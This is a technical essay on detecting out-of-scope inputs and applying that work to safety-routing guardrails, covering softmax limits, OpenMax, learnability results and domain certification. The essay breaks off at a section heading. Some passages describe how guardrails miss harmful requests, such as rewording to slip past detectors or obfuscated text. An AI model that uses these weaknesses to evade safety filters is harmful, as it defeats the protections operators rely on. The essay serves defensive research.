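# Detecting out-of-scope inputs in chat systems, and what it offers safety routing

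## Intents, safety routes and inputs that fit no category

Out-of-scope detection is the task of recognising that a message to a chat system fits none of the system's categories. Dialogue researchers have studied it for years in task-oriented systems, the assistants that banks, airlines and device makers build to carry out a limited set of requests. It is part of a wider machine learning problem, open-set recognition, in which the test data may contain classes that were absent from training and that a classifier should reject. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) still describes out-of-scope detection as a key challenge.

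Assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, will attempt almost any request and have no list of supported tasks. But some of their operators now sort incoming messages by type of harm, then refuse the flagged ones or send them to another model or a person. This kind of classifier does have a list of categories, and people send it messages that its designers did not foresee. How much of the dialogue research applies to it depends on a few mechanisms and definitions that the two fields share.

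### From message to intent

The developer of a task-oriented system begins with a list of intents, which are the kinds of user requests the system can handle. For a bank these might be "check balance", "transfer money" and "report lost card". The developer collects example messages for each intent and trains a classifier on them. When a customer types "how much is in my savings?", the classifier scores every intent, the system selects the highest-scoring one, and ordinary code looks up the balance and fills in a reply.

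Most current classifiers first convert the message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, with similar meanings placed close together. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) uses a language model that produces 768 numbers per message. "How much is in my savings?" and "what's my balance" share few words, but their embeddings should be close together. The classifier learns which regions of the embedding space correspond to which intent.

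Customers do not know which intents a chat system supports, so they sometimes ask questions outside its scope. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the benchmark CLINC150, illustrates this with a personal-finance assistant. In one exchange, the system mistakes an unsupported question for a supported one and gives an unrelated answer. In another, it recognises that the question is out of scope and gives a fallback, the stock reply for messages that match no intent. Larson and colleagues consider an unrelated answer a worse error than an unnecessary fallback, which only prompts the user to try again or explains what the system can do.

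Commercial tools follow the same pattern. Google Cloud's *Intent matching*, a documentation page for the chatbot builder Dialogflow, says the software scores each intent from 0.0 to 1.0 for confidence and returns the highest-scoring one if it reaches a threshold. Otherwise, it matches the fallback intent. Google Cloud's *Default intents* gives "I didn't get that. Can you say it again?" as a typical reply, and explains how developers can add negative examples, which are messages to turn away. A room-booking service that expects "I'd like to book a room" can list "I'd like to buy a book about rooms" as a negative example.

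A fallback is weak evidence that the message was out of scope. In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) collected six months of fallbacks from a German-language smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people. About 6–7% of all requests ended in a fallback. Of the 3,030 distinct utterances they labelled, 70.6% were speech not addressed to the assistant, such as a radio in the background, and 24.1% were supported requests that the assistant had failed to match. Only 3.4% were clear requests for something it could not do. These counts exclude repeated utterances, as well as unsupported requests that scored above the threshold and so never reached the fallback.

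### Why softmax always finds an intent

A classifier's raw scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The usual way to turn them into probabilities is the softmax function: raise *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divide each result by the sum of all the results. For scores z₁ to z_K over K intents, the probability of intent i is

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose a customer types "purple seven under Tuesday", and the three banking intents get scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. The exponentials are 7.389, 1.649 and 1.105, their sum is 10.143, and the probabilities are 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11. The output is "check balance" with a probability of 0.73, although the message means nothing.

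The formula makes the probabilities add up to 1 over the listed intents, so no share remains for "none of these", and the top intent always gets at least 1/K. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of −8.0, −9.5 and −9.9 might look like strong evidence against every intent, but they also give 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11. The top probability measures how far the best intent is ahead of the others, and a message can favour one intent while being unrelated to all of them.

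Better training on the known intents does not remove the difficulty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs. It may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the airplane has a feature that separates the two animals, because nothing in training required the classifier to learn what an airplane lacks. Rasa, which makes chatbot software, warns developers in *Confidence and Fallback Intents* that a confidence score is not a true probability that the prediction is correct.

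The top probability can be misleading as a measure of confidence, but it still ranks inputs fairly well. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. Even so, a correctly classified digit scored higher than a noise image about 90% of the time. Their baseline detector rejects any input whose top probability falls below a threshold. The customer who typed nonsense would get the fallback with a threshold of 0.8, but an account balance with a threshold of 0.7.

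Other detectors use distances between embeddings. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) find the centre of each intent's training examples and measure the Mahalanobis distance from a new message to the nearest centre. This distance accounts for the examples spreading more widely in some directions than in others. A message can be far from every centre, which softmax probabilities cannot represent. This detector also needs someone to choose a threshold.

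### The same design with harms for intents

Safety routing means refusing a message or passing it to another model or a person, depending on how risky it is judged to be. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), OpenAI's head of ChatGPT uses the term for a feature that may switch models mid-chat when a conversation turns to sensitive or emotional topics. A category-based version replaces the intent classifier with a guardrail, a component that checks messages to or from a language model and can block or redirect them. Its list of categories is a harm taxonomy, which might include violence, self-harm, weapons and fraud. A match triggers a safety route, just as a match in the banking bot triggers a balance lookup.

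The two designs treat a message that fits no category differently. If a message matches no intent, a banking bot has nothing to do, so it asks the customer to rephrase. If a message matches no harm category, it usually counts as harmless, and the assistant answers it. This is right for most traffic, because most requests, such as one for a lentil soup recipe, are harmless. But a request involving a harm that nobody foresaw when writing the taxonomy also matches no category, and the guardrail's output is the same for both requests.

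Adding a "safe" label does not help much. Softmax then divides the probability between "safe" and the listed harms, so the classifier may label an unlisted harm "safe" because no listed harm is a closer match.

The default for messages that match no category is a safety decision, even if it looks like an engineering detail. If the assistant answers them, it will also answer harmful requests that no category covers. If it refuses them, over-refusal (refusing or redirecting a harmless request, such as one for a soup recipe) will block most of the service. One compromise is a catch-all category, such as Anthropic's "general_harms", which is for requests in usage-policy areas outside its named categories. But a catch-all still requires a judgement that the message is harmful, and developers will find it harder to collect examples for a category whose contents they cannot list.

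### Out of scope, out of distribution, harmful

Unmatched messages don't all have one thing in common, which makes it harder to choose a default for them. Treating three separate properties as one adds to the confusion. A message is out of scope if it fits none of the categories a system defines. It is out of distribution if it is unlike the data developers used to fit the detector. It is harmful if answering it or acting on it would contribute to someone's injury or loss, including the user's.

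Take a bank assistant with the same intents as before, whose developers trained it on short, polite banking messages in standard English:

| Message | Fits an intent? | Resembles the training data? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prithee, what coin remaineth in my purse?" | Yes | No | No |
| "Can I get a loan for a used car?" | No | Yes, in topic and style | No |
| "Purple seven under Tuesday" | No | No | No |
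| "Move Grandma's savings to my account before she notices." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "What should I tell Grandma so she gives me her card PIN?" | No | Yes, in topic and style | Yes |
| A request for bomb-making instructions with every word spelled backwards | No | No | Yes |

A detector of unusual text would stop a bank customer who writes like Shakespeare, even though the bank can serve that customer. It would pass a plainly worded request to steal from the user's grandmother by transferring her money. An out-of-scope detector would pass that request too, because "transfer money" is one of the bank's listed intents. Scope also depends on which list is used, since the Shakespearean message is in scope for the bank's intents but outside any harm taxonomy.

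The loan question is harder to classify than its row suggests. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish two ways text can differ from the training data. In a semantic shift, the message belongs to a new class, as when someone asks a flight-booking system for meal vouchers. In a background shift, the style or subject changes but the old classes still apply, as when a classifier of film reviews receives book reviews. By this distinction, the loan question is out of distribution as well as out of scope, because its class is new even if its wording is familiar. If the developers had put loan questions into the training data under the label "other", it would be in distribution but still out of scope.

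One of their experiments shows why unfamiliarity is a poor reason to reject text. A classifier trained to tell positive from negative film reviews in one collection scored 93.8% there and 92.0% on reviews from another. Yet a detector that used a language model to measure how predictable the text was ranked the new reviews as stranger than the old ones in 97.9% of comparisons. Rejecting the new reviews would have discarded inputs that the classifier handled well.

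A filter can also make the opposite mistake and miss a harm described in ordinary words. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) tested a filter on requests to a video generator. The filter blocked 97.9% of the harmful requests in a benchmark, but only 21.8% of 509 requests that had an unsafe intention behind them and never named the harm. It blocked nearly the same share, 20.8%, of 130 plainly benign requests in risky domains, so whether it blocked a request in these two groups had almost no relation to what the writer wanted. Video requests differ from conversation, but OpenAI reports a similar difficulty in chats, where the signs of risk may be faint or scattered over many otherwise unremarkable messages.

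Some safety research deliberately merges the properties. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) fits a detector to safe prompts alone and treats adversarial prompts, toxic content and off-topic queries as samples from a single unknown "harmful" distribution. A considerable advantage is that nobody has to list the harms in advance. Whether the approach works depends on how often harmful messages are unusual and harmless ones are typical in the traffic a particular assistant receives.

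### Recall, AUROC and FPR@95

To score a detector, researchers name the class they want it to catch, called the positive class. For a guardrail, this would normally be harmful messages. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of positives that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags. A looser threshold tends to raise both rates.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and the area under it equals the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0, though many papers multiply these values by 100. If three harmful messages score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the harmful message scores higher in five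 of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

FPR@95 is the share of acceptable inputs that a detector wrongly flags at a single threshold, the one set to catch 95% of the inputs it should catch. A guardrail with an FPR@95 of 20% would stop one in five harmless messages when set to catch 95% of harmful ones.

Papers differ on which class counts as positive. This choice affects FPR@95 but not AUROC, which Hendrycks and Gimpel point out is unchanged when the classes are exchanged and the sign of the scores is reversed. Chen and Yu (2021), in *GOLD*, count out-of-scope messages as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of supported requests that raise a false alarm. *Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU* (2021) counts supported requests as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of out-of-scope messages the system accepts when it accepts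 95% of supported requests.

The two definitions can give very different numbers. On CLINC150, Podolskiy and colleagues report 31.2% for an older type of neural network when out-of-scope messages are positive and 50.7% when supported requests are positive, with an AUROC of 90.9 either way. Talur and colleagues got 38.0% and 75.4% for one detector with only five training examples per intent. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found that papers on detecting unfamiliar images cite one another and switch between the definitions without saying so. Papers still differ, as *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) takes familiar inputs as positive, while Ganguly and colleagues take harmful ones. For a guardrail, one version of the number measures over-refusal and the other measures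 missed harm, so a comparison between papers means little until the reader has checked which definition each paper uses.

### When harm is rare

Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 depends on how common harmful messages are. The share of flags that are correct, called precision, depends on it heavily.

Suppose 100,000 messages arrive and 100 of them are harmful. A detector with 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate catches 95 of the harmful messages and misses 5. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which makes 1,998. Of its 2,093 flags, 95 are right, or about 4.5%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, the same detector would be right in 98% of its flags. With p for the share of harmful messages, R for recall and F for the false positive rate,

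precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

Better recall would hardly improve precision here. Even a detector that caught all 100 harmful messages would have a precision of only 4.8%. The false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct.

A harm rate on the order of one in a thousand is plausible for some risks. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and that 0.15% express suicidal intent. The share of messages is probably lower, since these users presumably send many other messages. The same arithmetic applies outside safety. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of language models that check citations for errors, calculates that if 2% of entries are faulty, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false alarms.

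The 2% false positive rate in the worked example is optimistic for some kinds of traffic, because it holds only for harmless messages like those in the test. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) examined detectors that read a language model's internal activations and found that low false blocking on one benchmark did not carry over to legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones. Its reference detectors blocked between 9 and 18 of 70 such requests, or 13% to 26%. A nurse asking about overdoses would therefore be wrongly blocked far more often than someone asking about an everyday topic.

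The effect of the 1,998 false alarms depends on where the system sends flagged messages. If they all go to a human reviewer, the reviewer reads 22 messages for each real case. If the system refuses them, 1,998 harmless requests go unanswered. If they go to a slower and more careful model, those users may only have a short wait, so an operator could accept a threshold that would be indefensible for refusals.

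## What theory proves about rejecting unknown inputs

A test score measures performance only on the unknown inputs in the test set, but a proof can also cover inputs outside it if its assumptions hold. Much of this theory comes from image recognition, but it is about vectors, so it applies equally to the embeddings of chat messages.

### Open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave open-set recognition a formal definition. They start from something a developer does know, which is where the training examples lie. Far from all of them, in what they call open space, there is no good reason to assign any known label. Open space risk is the share of the region labelled as a known class that lies out there. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere, let O be the open space that carries the label, and let S be a ball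 large enough to contain both O and the training examples. Then

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

A risk of 0.9 for "check balance" means that 90% of the volume with that label is far from any example of someone checking a balance.

A classifier could keep this risk low by labelling almost nothing as known, so the objective also counts ordinary error on the training data, R_E. The task is to find the function f that minimises

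R_O(f) + λR_E(f),

where the constant λ sets how heavily training errors weigh against open space. The sum does not rule out a classifier that accepts only tiny bubbles around its training examples, because both terms would then be close to zero. Limits on which functions the classifier may use have to prevent that.

Linear classifiers do badly on this measure. They separate classes with a flat boundary, and everything on one side of it gets the label, however far away it is. To put a number on this, Scheirer and colleagues draw a ball of radius r around the training data and a larger ball of radius R around that, and count everything between the two as open space. If the boundary runs through the centre, the risk in d dimensions is

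1 − (r/R)^d.

In two dimensions, an outer ball ten times as wide gives a risk of 0.99. In 768 dimensions, a common size for message embeddings, an outer ball only 1% wider gives a risk of 0.9995. As R grows, the risk tends to 1.

A threshold on the softmax probability leaves the accepted region unbounded, because with linear scores the top intent's lead keeps growing as a message moves straight away from the boundary. The classifier is therefore most confident about messages far from its training examples. Suppose there are two intents and "check balance" leads by 2 at some point, which gives it a probability of 0.88. Ten times as far from the boundary, its lead is 20 and its probability is within about two billionths of 1.

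The 2013 paper addresses this by adding a second plane parallel to the first, so that the class occupies the slab between them. If the class is "dog", the second plane can exclude a raccoon that lies far beyond the dogs. The slab's share of the ball approaches zero as the ball grows, but the slab still extends infinitely.

Open space risk measures the volume of a region, but the region's effect on a bank depends on how many customer messages land there. Even a large region does no harm if it receives none. Scheirer and colleagues used volume because nobody knows how common the unknown classes are, and they present their formula as one of several possible definitions.

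### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduces OpenMax, a method meant to limit open space risk in existing neural networks by replacing only the softmax step. OpenMax uses the network's raw scores, one per class, which Bendale and Boult call the activation vector. Related classes tend to score highly together. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for other sharks and for large fish, but not for baseballs. An unknown input may score highly for one class and still have the wrong pattern of scores across the rest.

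OpenMax first needs some calibration on the training data. For each class, it takes the examples that the network classified correctly, averages their activation vectors to get a class mean, and measures how far each example lies from that mean. It then fits a Weibull distribution to the largest of these distances (the 20 largest, in the main experiments). The choice comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. The fitted curve converts a distance d into the probability that an input is an outlier for the class,

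W(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − t)/s)^c) for d > t,

where t, s and c are the fitted shift, scale and shape. An ordinary distance gives a value near 0, and one larger than almost any in the training data gives a value near 1.

When a new input arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by score and revises the top α of them. The class at rank i, with score v_i and distance d_i from its mean, gets the weight

w_i = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · W_i(d_i),

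and its new score is w_i v_i. (The algorithm as printed has the exponential where W belongs. Taken literally, it would penalise inputs close to the class mean, the reverse of what the text describes.) Whatever the classes lose goes to an added class, "unknown", whose score is the sum of all the v_i(1 − w_i). Softmax then runs over the known classes and "unknown" together. OpenMax rejects the input if "unknown" comes first, or if the top probability is below a threshold.

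The earlier input "purple seven under Tuesday" has scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 for the three banking intents. If W is 0.9 for each intent and α = 3, the weights are 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The revised scores are 0.8, 0.35 and 0.1, and "unknown" gets 1.35. The probability of "unknown" is then 0.45, while that of "check balance" drops from 0.73 to 0.26, so the customer gets the fallback.

OpenMax's arithmetic relies on positive scores. With the same weights, the earlier scores of −8.0, −9.5 and −9.9 would become −3.2, −6.65 and −9.9, and "unknown" would get −7.65. The probability of "check balance" would rise from 0.73 to 0.96. A developer who adapts OpenMax to a text classifier therefore has to check the range of the classifier's scores first.

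Bendale and Boult prove that thresholding the "unknown" probability controls open space risk. The proof depends on W increasing with distance from the class mean, so that support for a known class decreases as an input moves away. It covers only distance between activation vectors, so if the network gives two messages the same scores, OpenMax treats them alike, however different their text is.

They tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. The test set held 50,000 ordinary images, 15,000 from 360 categories absent from training, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which people can't recognize but the network labels with high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. Fitting the Weibull curve to more than 20 distances made OpenMax reject more unknown images but also more valid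 ones.

OpenMax failed mostly on unknown inputs that resembled known classes. Bendale and Boult say that it is unlikely to reject an unknown class that is a fine-grained variant of a known one, such as another species of shark. In the bank example, the equivalent is the question about a loan for a used car. *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) keeps the Weibull calibration but models the activation vectors directly, without class means or distances, and reports better results than OpenMax.

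### When detection is learnable

OpenMax guarantees that each known class has a limit, but not that the limit is in the right place. The developer has to work out where it should be using only examples of the known classes. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examine when those examples are enough in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper.

Their definition adapts the standard one from learning theory. An algorithm A receives a sample S of n known examples and returns a rule. Let R_D(h) be the error of a rule h on a test mixture D of known and unknown inputs. Detection is learnable over a collection of such mixtures if a single algorithm satisfies

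E[R_D(A(S)) − inf_h R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n)

for every D in the collection, with ε(n) falling to zero as n grows. In words, with enough examples the algorithm's rule comes as close as anyone likes to the best available rule, whichever unknowns turn up. Ordinary classification can meet this standard with no assumption about how the data are distributed. Fang and colleagues prove that detecting unknowns cannot, whether the measure is error or AUROC.

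In the bank example, everyone who types "what's my balance" might mean the bank account, or most of them might mean a loyalty card that the assistant does not support. The training examples all come from customers asking about bank accounts, so they are identical in both cases, and any algorithm learns the same rule from them. Accepting the message is right in the first case and usually wrong in the second, and more training examples of the same kind will not help the bank tell which case it is in.

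Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap, which occurs when the same words are sometimes in scope and sometimes out. A message unlike any in the sample may be a rare form of a supported request or something unsupported, and there is no way to tell which from the sample. For rules built from fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite.

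Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, try a weaker standard. They allow an algorithm to keep asking for examples until it has enough, with no limit fixed in advance. Even then, the absence of overlap does not guarantee success, which disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper. Their positive results need further assumptions:

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Can an algorithm eventually succeed? | Can it fix the number of examples in advance? |
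|---|---|---|
| None | Not in general | Not in general |
| A gap wider than a fixed distance separates known from unknown | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a limited diameter |
| Known or unknown inputs have a smoothly varying density | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a limited diameter |
| The known region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
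| The known region is convex and the known inputs have a density | Yes | No, even with a limited diameter |

If there is a gap between known and unknown inputs, so that every unknown input is more than a distance τ from every known one, a simple algorithm never accepts an unknown input. It accepts anything within τ of a training example and rejects the rest. As examples accumulate, the balls of radius τ around them cover more of the known region. Distance-based intent detectors rely on a similar kind of separation. But the number of balls needed to cover a region can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and sentence embeddings have hundreds, so the algorithm could need far more examples than any developer can collect.

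Fang and colleagues also find favourable cases. When there are finitely many possible distributions of known data, detection is learnable exactly when a condition they call compatibility holds. Roughly, one rule must be close to the best for every set of unknowns that could accompany the same known data. Image recognition is also favourable when the unknown images differ clearly from the known ones in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

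### Why the most probable input can be a strange one

A density model estimates how probable each input is, given the training data. Rejecting improbable inputs can miss unfamiliar ones, because in spaces with many dimensions density models can give unfamiliar data a high probability, sometimes higher than they give the training data. Ganguly and colleagues point to this failure, which Nalisnick and colleagues described in 2019.

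Language models can also give high probability to text that nobody would write. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, trained a small language model on computer science news and compared it with a larger one. The strings that both models rated most probable included "Nanaimo British Columbia" repeated over and over. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, a language model can easily predict the next repetition, so a long run of repetitions gets a very high probability.

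Such a result need not come from a fault in the model, as a biased coin shows. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads. It is about 10^70 times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails. Yet it will almost never occur, with a chance of about 10^−222, because it is a single sequence and there are an enormous number of mixed ones. A detector that rejects improbable sequences would still accept 1,000 heads.

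The alternative is to ask whether an input is about as probable as a normal one. The typical set contains the sequences x of length n for which

|−(1/n) log₂ p(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where H is the entropy, the average number of bits of surprise per flip. For this coin H is 0.971 bits. A sequence of 1,000 heads has only 0.737 bits per flip, so with a small ε the test rejects it for being too predictable.

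The same effect appears in the distances of embeddings from their centre. In 1,024 dimensions, points from a standard normal distribution lie about 32 units from the centre, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, even though the density is highest at the centre. Ganguly and colleagues found a similar hollow shell in the embeddings of 10,000 safe prompts, and their safety detector builds on this idea of typicality.

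Typicality is still a weak test when it uses probability alone. A run of 600 heads followed by 400 tails has exactly the same probability as a normal sequence, so it passes the test, even though anyone watching the coin would be suspicious. Likewise, a message can be as predictable as ordinary traffic and still contain a new kind of request.

### A guarantee about answers

Another solution compares two models, so that strings that are easy for any language model to predict no longer stand out. Emde and colleagues base a guarantee on such a comparison. Their method, VALID, checks the assistant's answer instead of the user's message. It uses a general language model L and a much smaller guide model G, which they train from scratch only on text from the permitted domain. G does not receive the prompt.

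For a prompt x, L proposes an answer y of N tokens (words or pieces of words). VALID accepts it if

log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN,

where L(y|x) is the probability of the answer given the prompt, G(y) is its probability under the guide, and k is a threshold. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times, after which the system abstains. If M is the combined system, then for every prompt x

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

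The system can return y only if y passes the test, which requires L(y|x) to be at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Each try draws y with probability L(y|x), and there are at most T tries, so the probability of returning y is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). This bound does not contain x, so it holds for every jailbreak, including those that nobody has invented yet.

Suppose L gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.1, while G gives each token 0.05 if the answer is in the domain and 0.01 if it is not. The log ratios are 1 and 3.3 per token, so with k = 2 the system accepts the in-domain answer and rejects the out-of-domain one. With one try, the bound for the out-of-domain answer is 2^20 × 0.01^10, or about 10^−14. To get that answer accepted, an attacker must find a prompt that makes L less likely to produce it.

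Emde and colleagues define a domain certificate ε as a limit on the probability of each answer in a forbidden set. They suggest that a service with 10 requests per second would need an ε of about 10^−9 to keep a forbidden answer to one a year. But the limit applies to a single exact wording, and instructions for tax fraud can be worded in a vast number of ways. If 10^12 wordings each have a limit of 10^−10, the limits add up to 100, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. They acknowledge that summing over all forbidden answers is infeasible, and in practice they compute the certificate on a finite test set.

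The main experiment used Llama-3-8B as a medical assistant, with a guide of 184 million parameters and general-knowledge answers as the forbidden set. To reach a certificate of 10^−5, the system had to refuse 15% of valid medical answers. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, the model's score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% at 10^−5 and 47.7% at 10^−10, because the system rejected more correct answers as the limit tightened.

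The guide doesn't take the prompt as input, which makes the proof possible but also causes errors. A tax assistant might correctly answer "once a year" when asked how often a report is due, and the same answer would pass if someone asked how often to shower. A small guide also has trouble telling a true statement from its opposite. Emde and colleagues say that VALID can stop a model from discussing subjects outside its domain, but probably cannot align it with what its operator wants.

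*Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the guide with a pretrained model of about a billion parameters, fine-tuned on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 on other subjects. One version, PRISM-GA, is trained to make the medical answers more probable and the others less probable. Another, PRISM-BC, turns the guide into a classifier that scores whole answers.

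Both did better than the original. For real conversations from a public collection, VALID had to refuse more than half of the valid medical answers to reach any meaningful certificate, while PRISM-GA and PRISM-BC could keep refusals below 20%. The PubMedQA scores were further apart:

| Guide | Score at ε = 10^−5 | Score at ε = 10^−10 |
|---|---|---|
| VALID, as Emde and colleagues measured it | 66.7% | 47.7% |
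| VALID, as Zhang and colleagues measured it | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.4% | 72.4% |

Without a certificate, the model scored 72.5% in the newer tests. The two sets of results for VALID may differ because they used different forbidden sets, since the threshold has to hold for the worst answer in the set. If so, the drop in score from requiring a certificate depends heavily on which forbidden answers the developer included.

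PRISM-BC loses almost nothing as the certificate tightens, and the proof helps explain why. The proof uses only the fact that G does not depend on the prompt, not that G is a probability, so a classifier's score can replace G. However, an ordinary output filter that reads only the answer also satisfies the theorem, because any answer it always blocks has probability zero whatever the prompt. The hard part is blocking forbidden answers that nobody tested, and the evidence that PRISM-BC can do this is experimental. Its AUROCs were 0.999 and 0.998 on non-medical conversations from two collections absent from its training data, but only 0.924 on false medical claims written in a convincing style.

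### Whether chat traffic meets the assumptions

OpenMax helps only if the network's scores for unknown inputs are far from its scores for known ones. That may well be true of random text. It is probably not true of the request to move Grandma's savings, and people who want to get past a detector can reword a message until its scores are close enough to those of known inputs to be accepted.

The learnability results that assume a gap need a stronger condition, that every unknown message is at least a minimum distance from every known one. Chat doesn't meet this condition, because someone can turn a harmless question into a harmful one a word at a time, and each step may move the embedding only slightly. A nurse and a person in danger can even ask how much of a drug is fatal in exactly the same words, which leaves no distance between their messages. If the system sees only that message, this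 is the overlap covered by Fang and colleagues' impossibility result, and even the best possible rule will be wrong about one of the two people. Earlier turns of the conversation may distinguish them, so a detector that also reads those turns has an easier problem.

Chat technically meets one condition, a finite number of possible messages, because vocabularies and message lengths are limited. But 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10^100 messages, and at that scale a guarantee that requires an unlimited supply of examples is of little use. These results also assume that the training examples come from the same distribution as the supported requests that arrive later. In Schneider and colleagues' smartwatch logs, some supported requests ended in a fallback, which suggests that real users phrase things in ways developers do not expect.

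Domain certification is the only one of these guarantees that holds against a hostile user, because it assumes nothing about the prompts. It does require the permitted domain to be narrow enough for a guide model to learn, and it must be possible to tell from the answer alone whether it belongs to that domain. A medical or banking assistant can come close to meeting these conditions, but a general assistant cannot. Its permitted domain includes chemistry, medicine, fiction and nearly everything else, and a guide model trained on all of that would assign fairly high probability to many harmful answers.

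## How out-of-scope test sets were built, and what classifiers scored on them

Few of these guarantees hold for ordinary chat, so developers mostly judge detectors by experiment. These experiments need out-of-scope messages, which are hard to collect because researchers who write their own will only write the kinds that come to mind.

### CLINC150

Larson and colleagues built CLINC150 by paying crowd workers 20 cents per task. They asked workers what they would say to an artificial assistant about a given topic, then grouped the answers by hand into 150 intents across 10 domains, such as banking, travel and cooking. They used further tasks to bring each intent up to 100 training queries, 20 for validation and 30 for testing, for a total of 22,500.

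Some of the 1,200 out-of-scope queries were mistakes, where a worker tried to write a query for one of the 150 intents but wrote one that fit none of them. Workers wrote the rest from prompts based on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four queries per prompt to keep them varied. Only about 69% of the queries written for these prompts were out of scope, so someone who knew all the intents had to check every one. The out-of-scope queries include "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". The same kind of workers wrote the in-scope queries, so a detector can't tell the two groups apart by style alone.

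Larson and colleagues also kept all of a worker's in-scope queries together in the training, validation or test set. Otherwise, a classifier might do well on a test query because it had trained on a similar one by the same worker. They split the out-of-scope queries by prompt, with 100 for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

Larson and colleagues compared three ways to reject a query. One adds a 151st intent, "out of scope", and trains the classifier on examples of it. Another rejects a query when the classifier's top probability falls below a threshold. The third, a two-stage method, first uses a separate classifier to decide whether the query is in scope, and chooses an intent only if it is. The table gives some of the results for BERT, a language model they fine-tuned on their data, and for a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network that takes sentence embeddings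 as input.

| Method | Classifier | Out-of-scope training examples | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | BERT | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class | BERT | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Extra class | Rasa | 250 | 90.9% | 66.0% |
| Threshold | BERT | None | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Two-stage | BERT | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Two-stage | Multilayer perceptron | 250 | 90.1% | 52.8% |
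| Two-stage | BERT | 250, plus 14,750 Wikipedia sentences | 96.0% | 40.4% |

With the extra class and 100 examples, BERT classified nearly every supported query correctly but labeled 597 of the 1,000 out-of-scope queries as supported. Google's Dialogflow detected only 14.0% of the out-of-scope queries in the same setting. Rasa had the highest recall of any system, 66.0%, but needed 150 more out-of-scope examples, which are expensive to collect. The Wikipedia sentences were a cheaper substitute but didn't improve BERT's recall, probably because encyclopedia sentences look nothing like requests to an assistant.

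Larson and colleagues chose the threshold with the best validation score over all intents, counting "out of scope" as one more intent. Out-of-scope queries made up 3% of the validation data but 18% of the test data, so this method gave little weight to catching them. A stricter threshold would have raised out-of-scope recall above 52.3% and lowered in-scope accuracy.

Newer models do much better. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, given only the list of intents, reached 85.6% recall.

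### Hiding intents to create unknown ones

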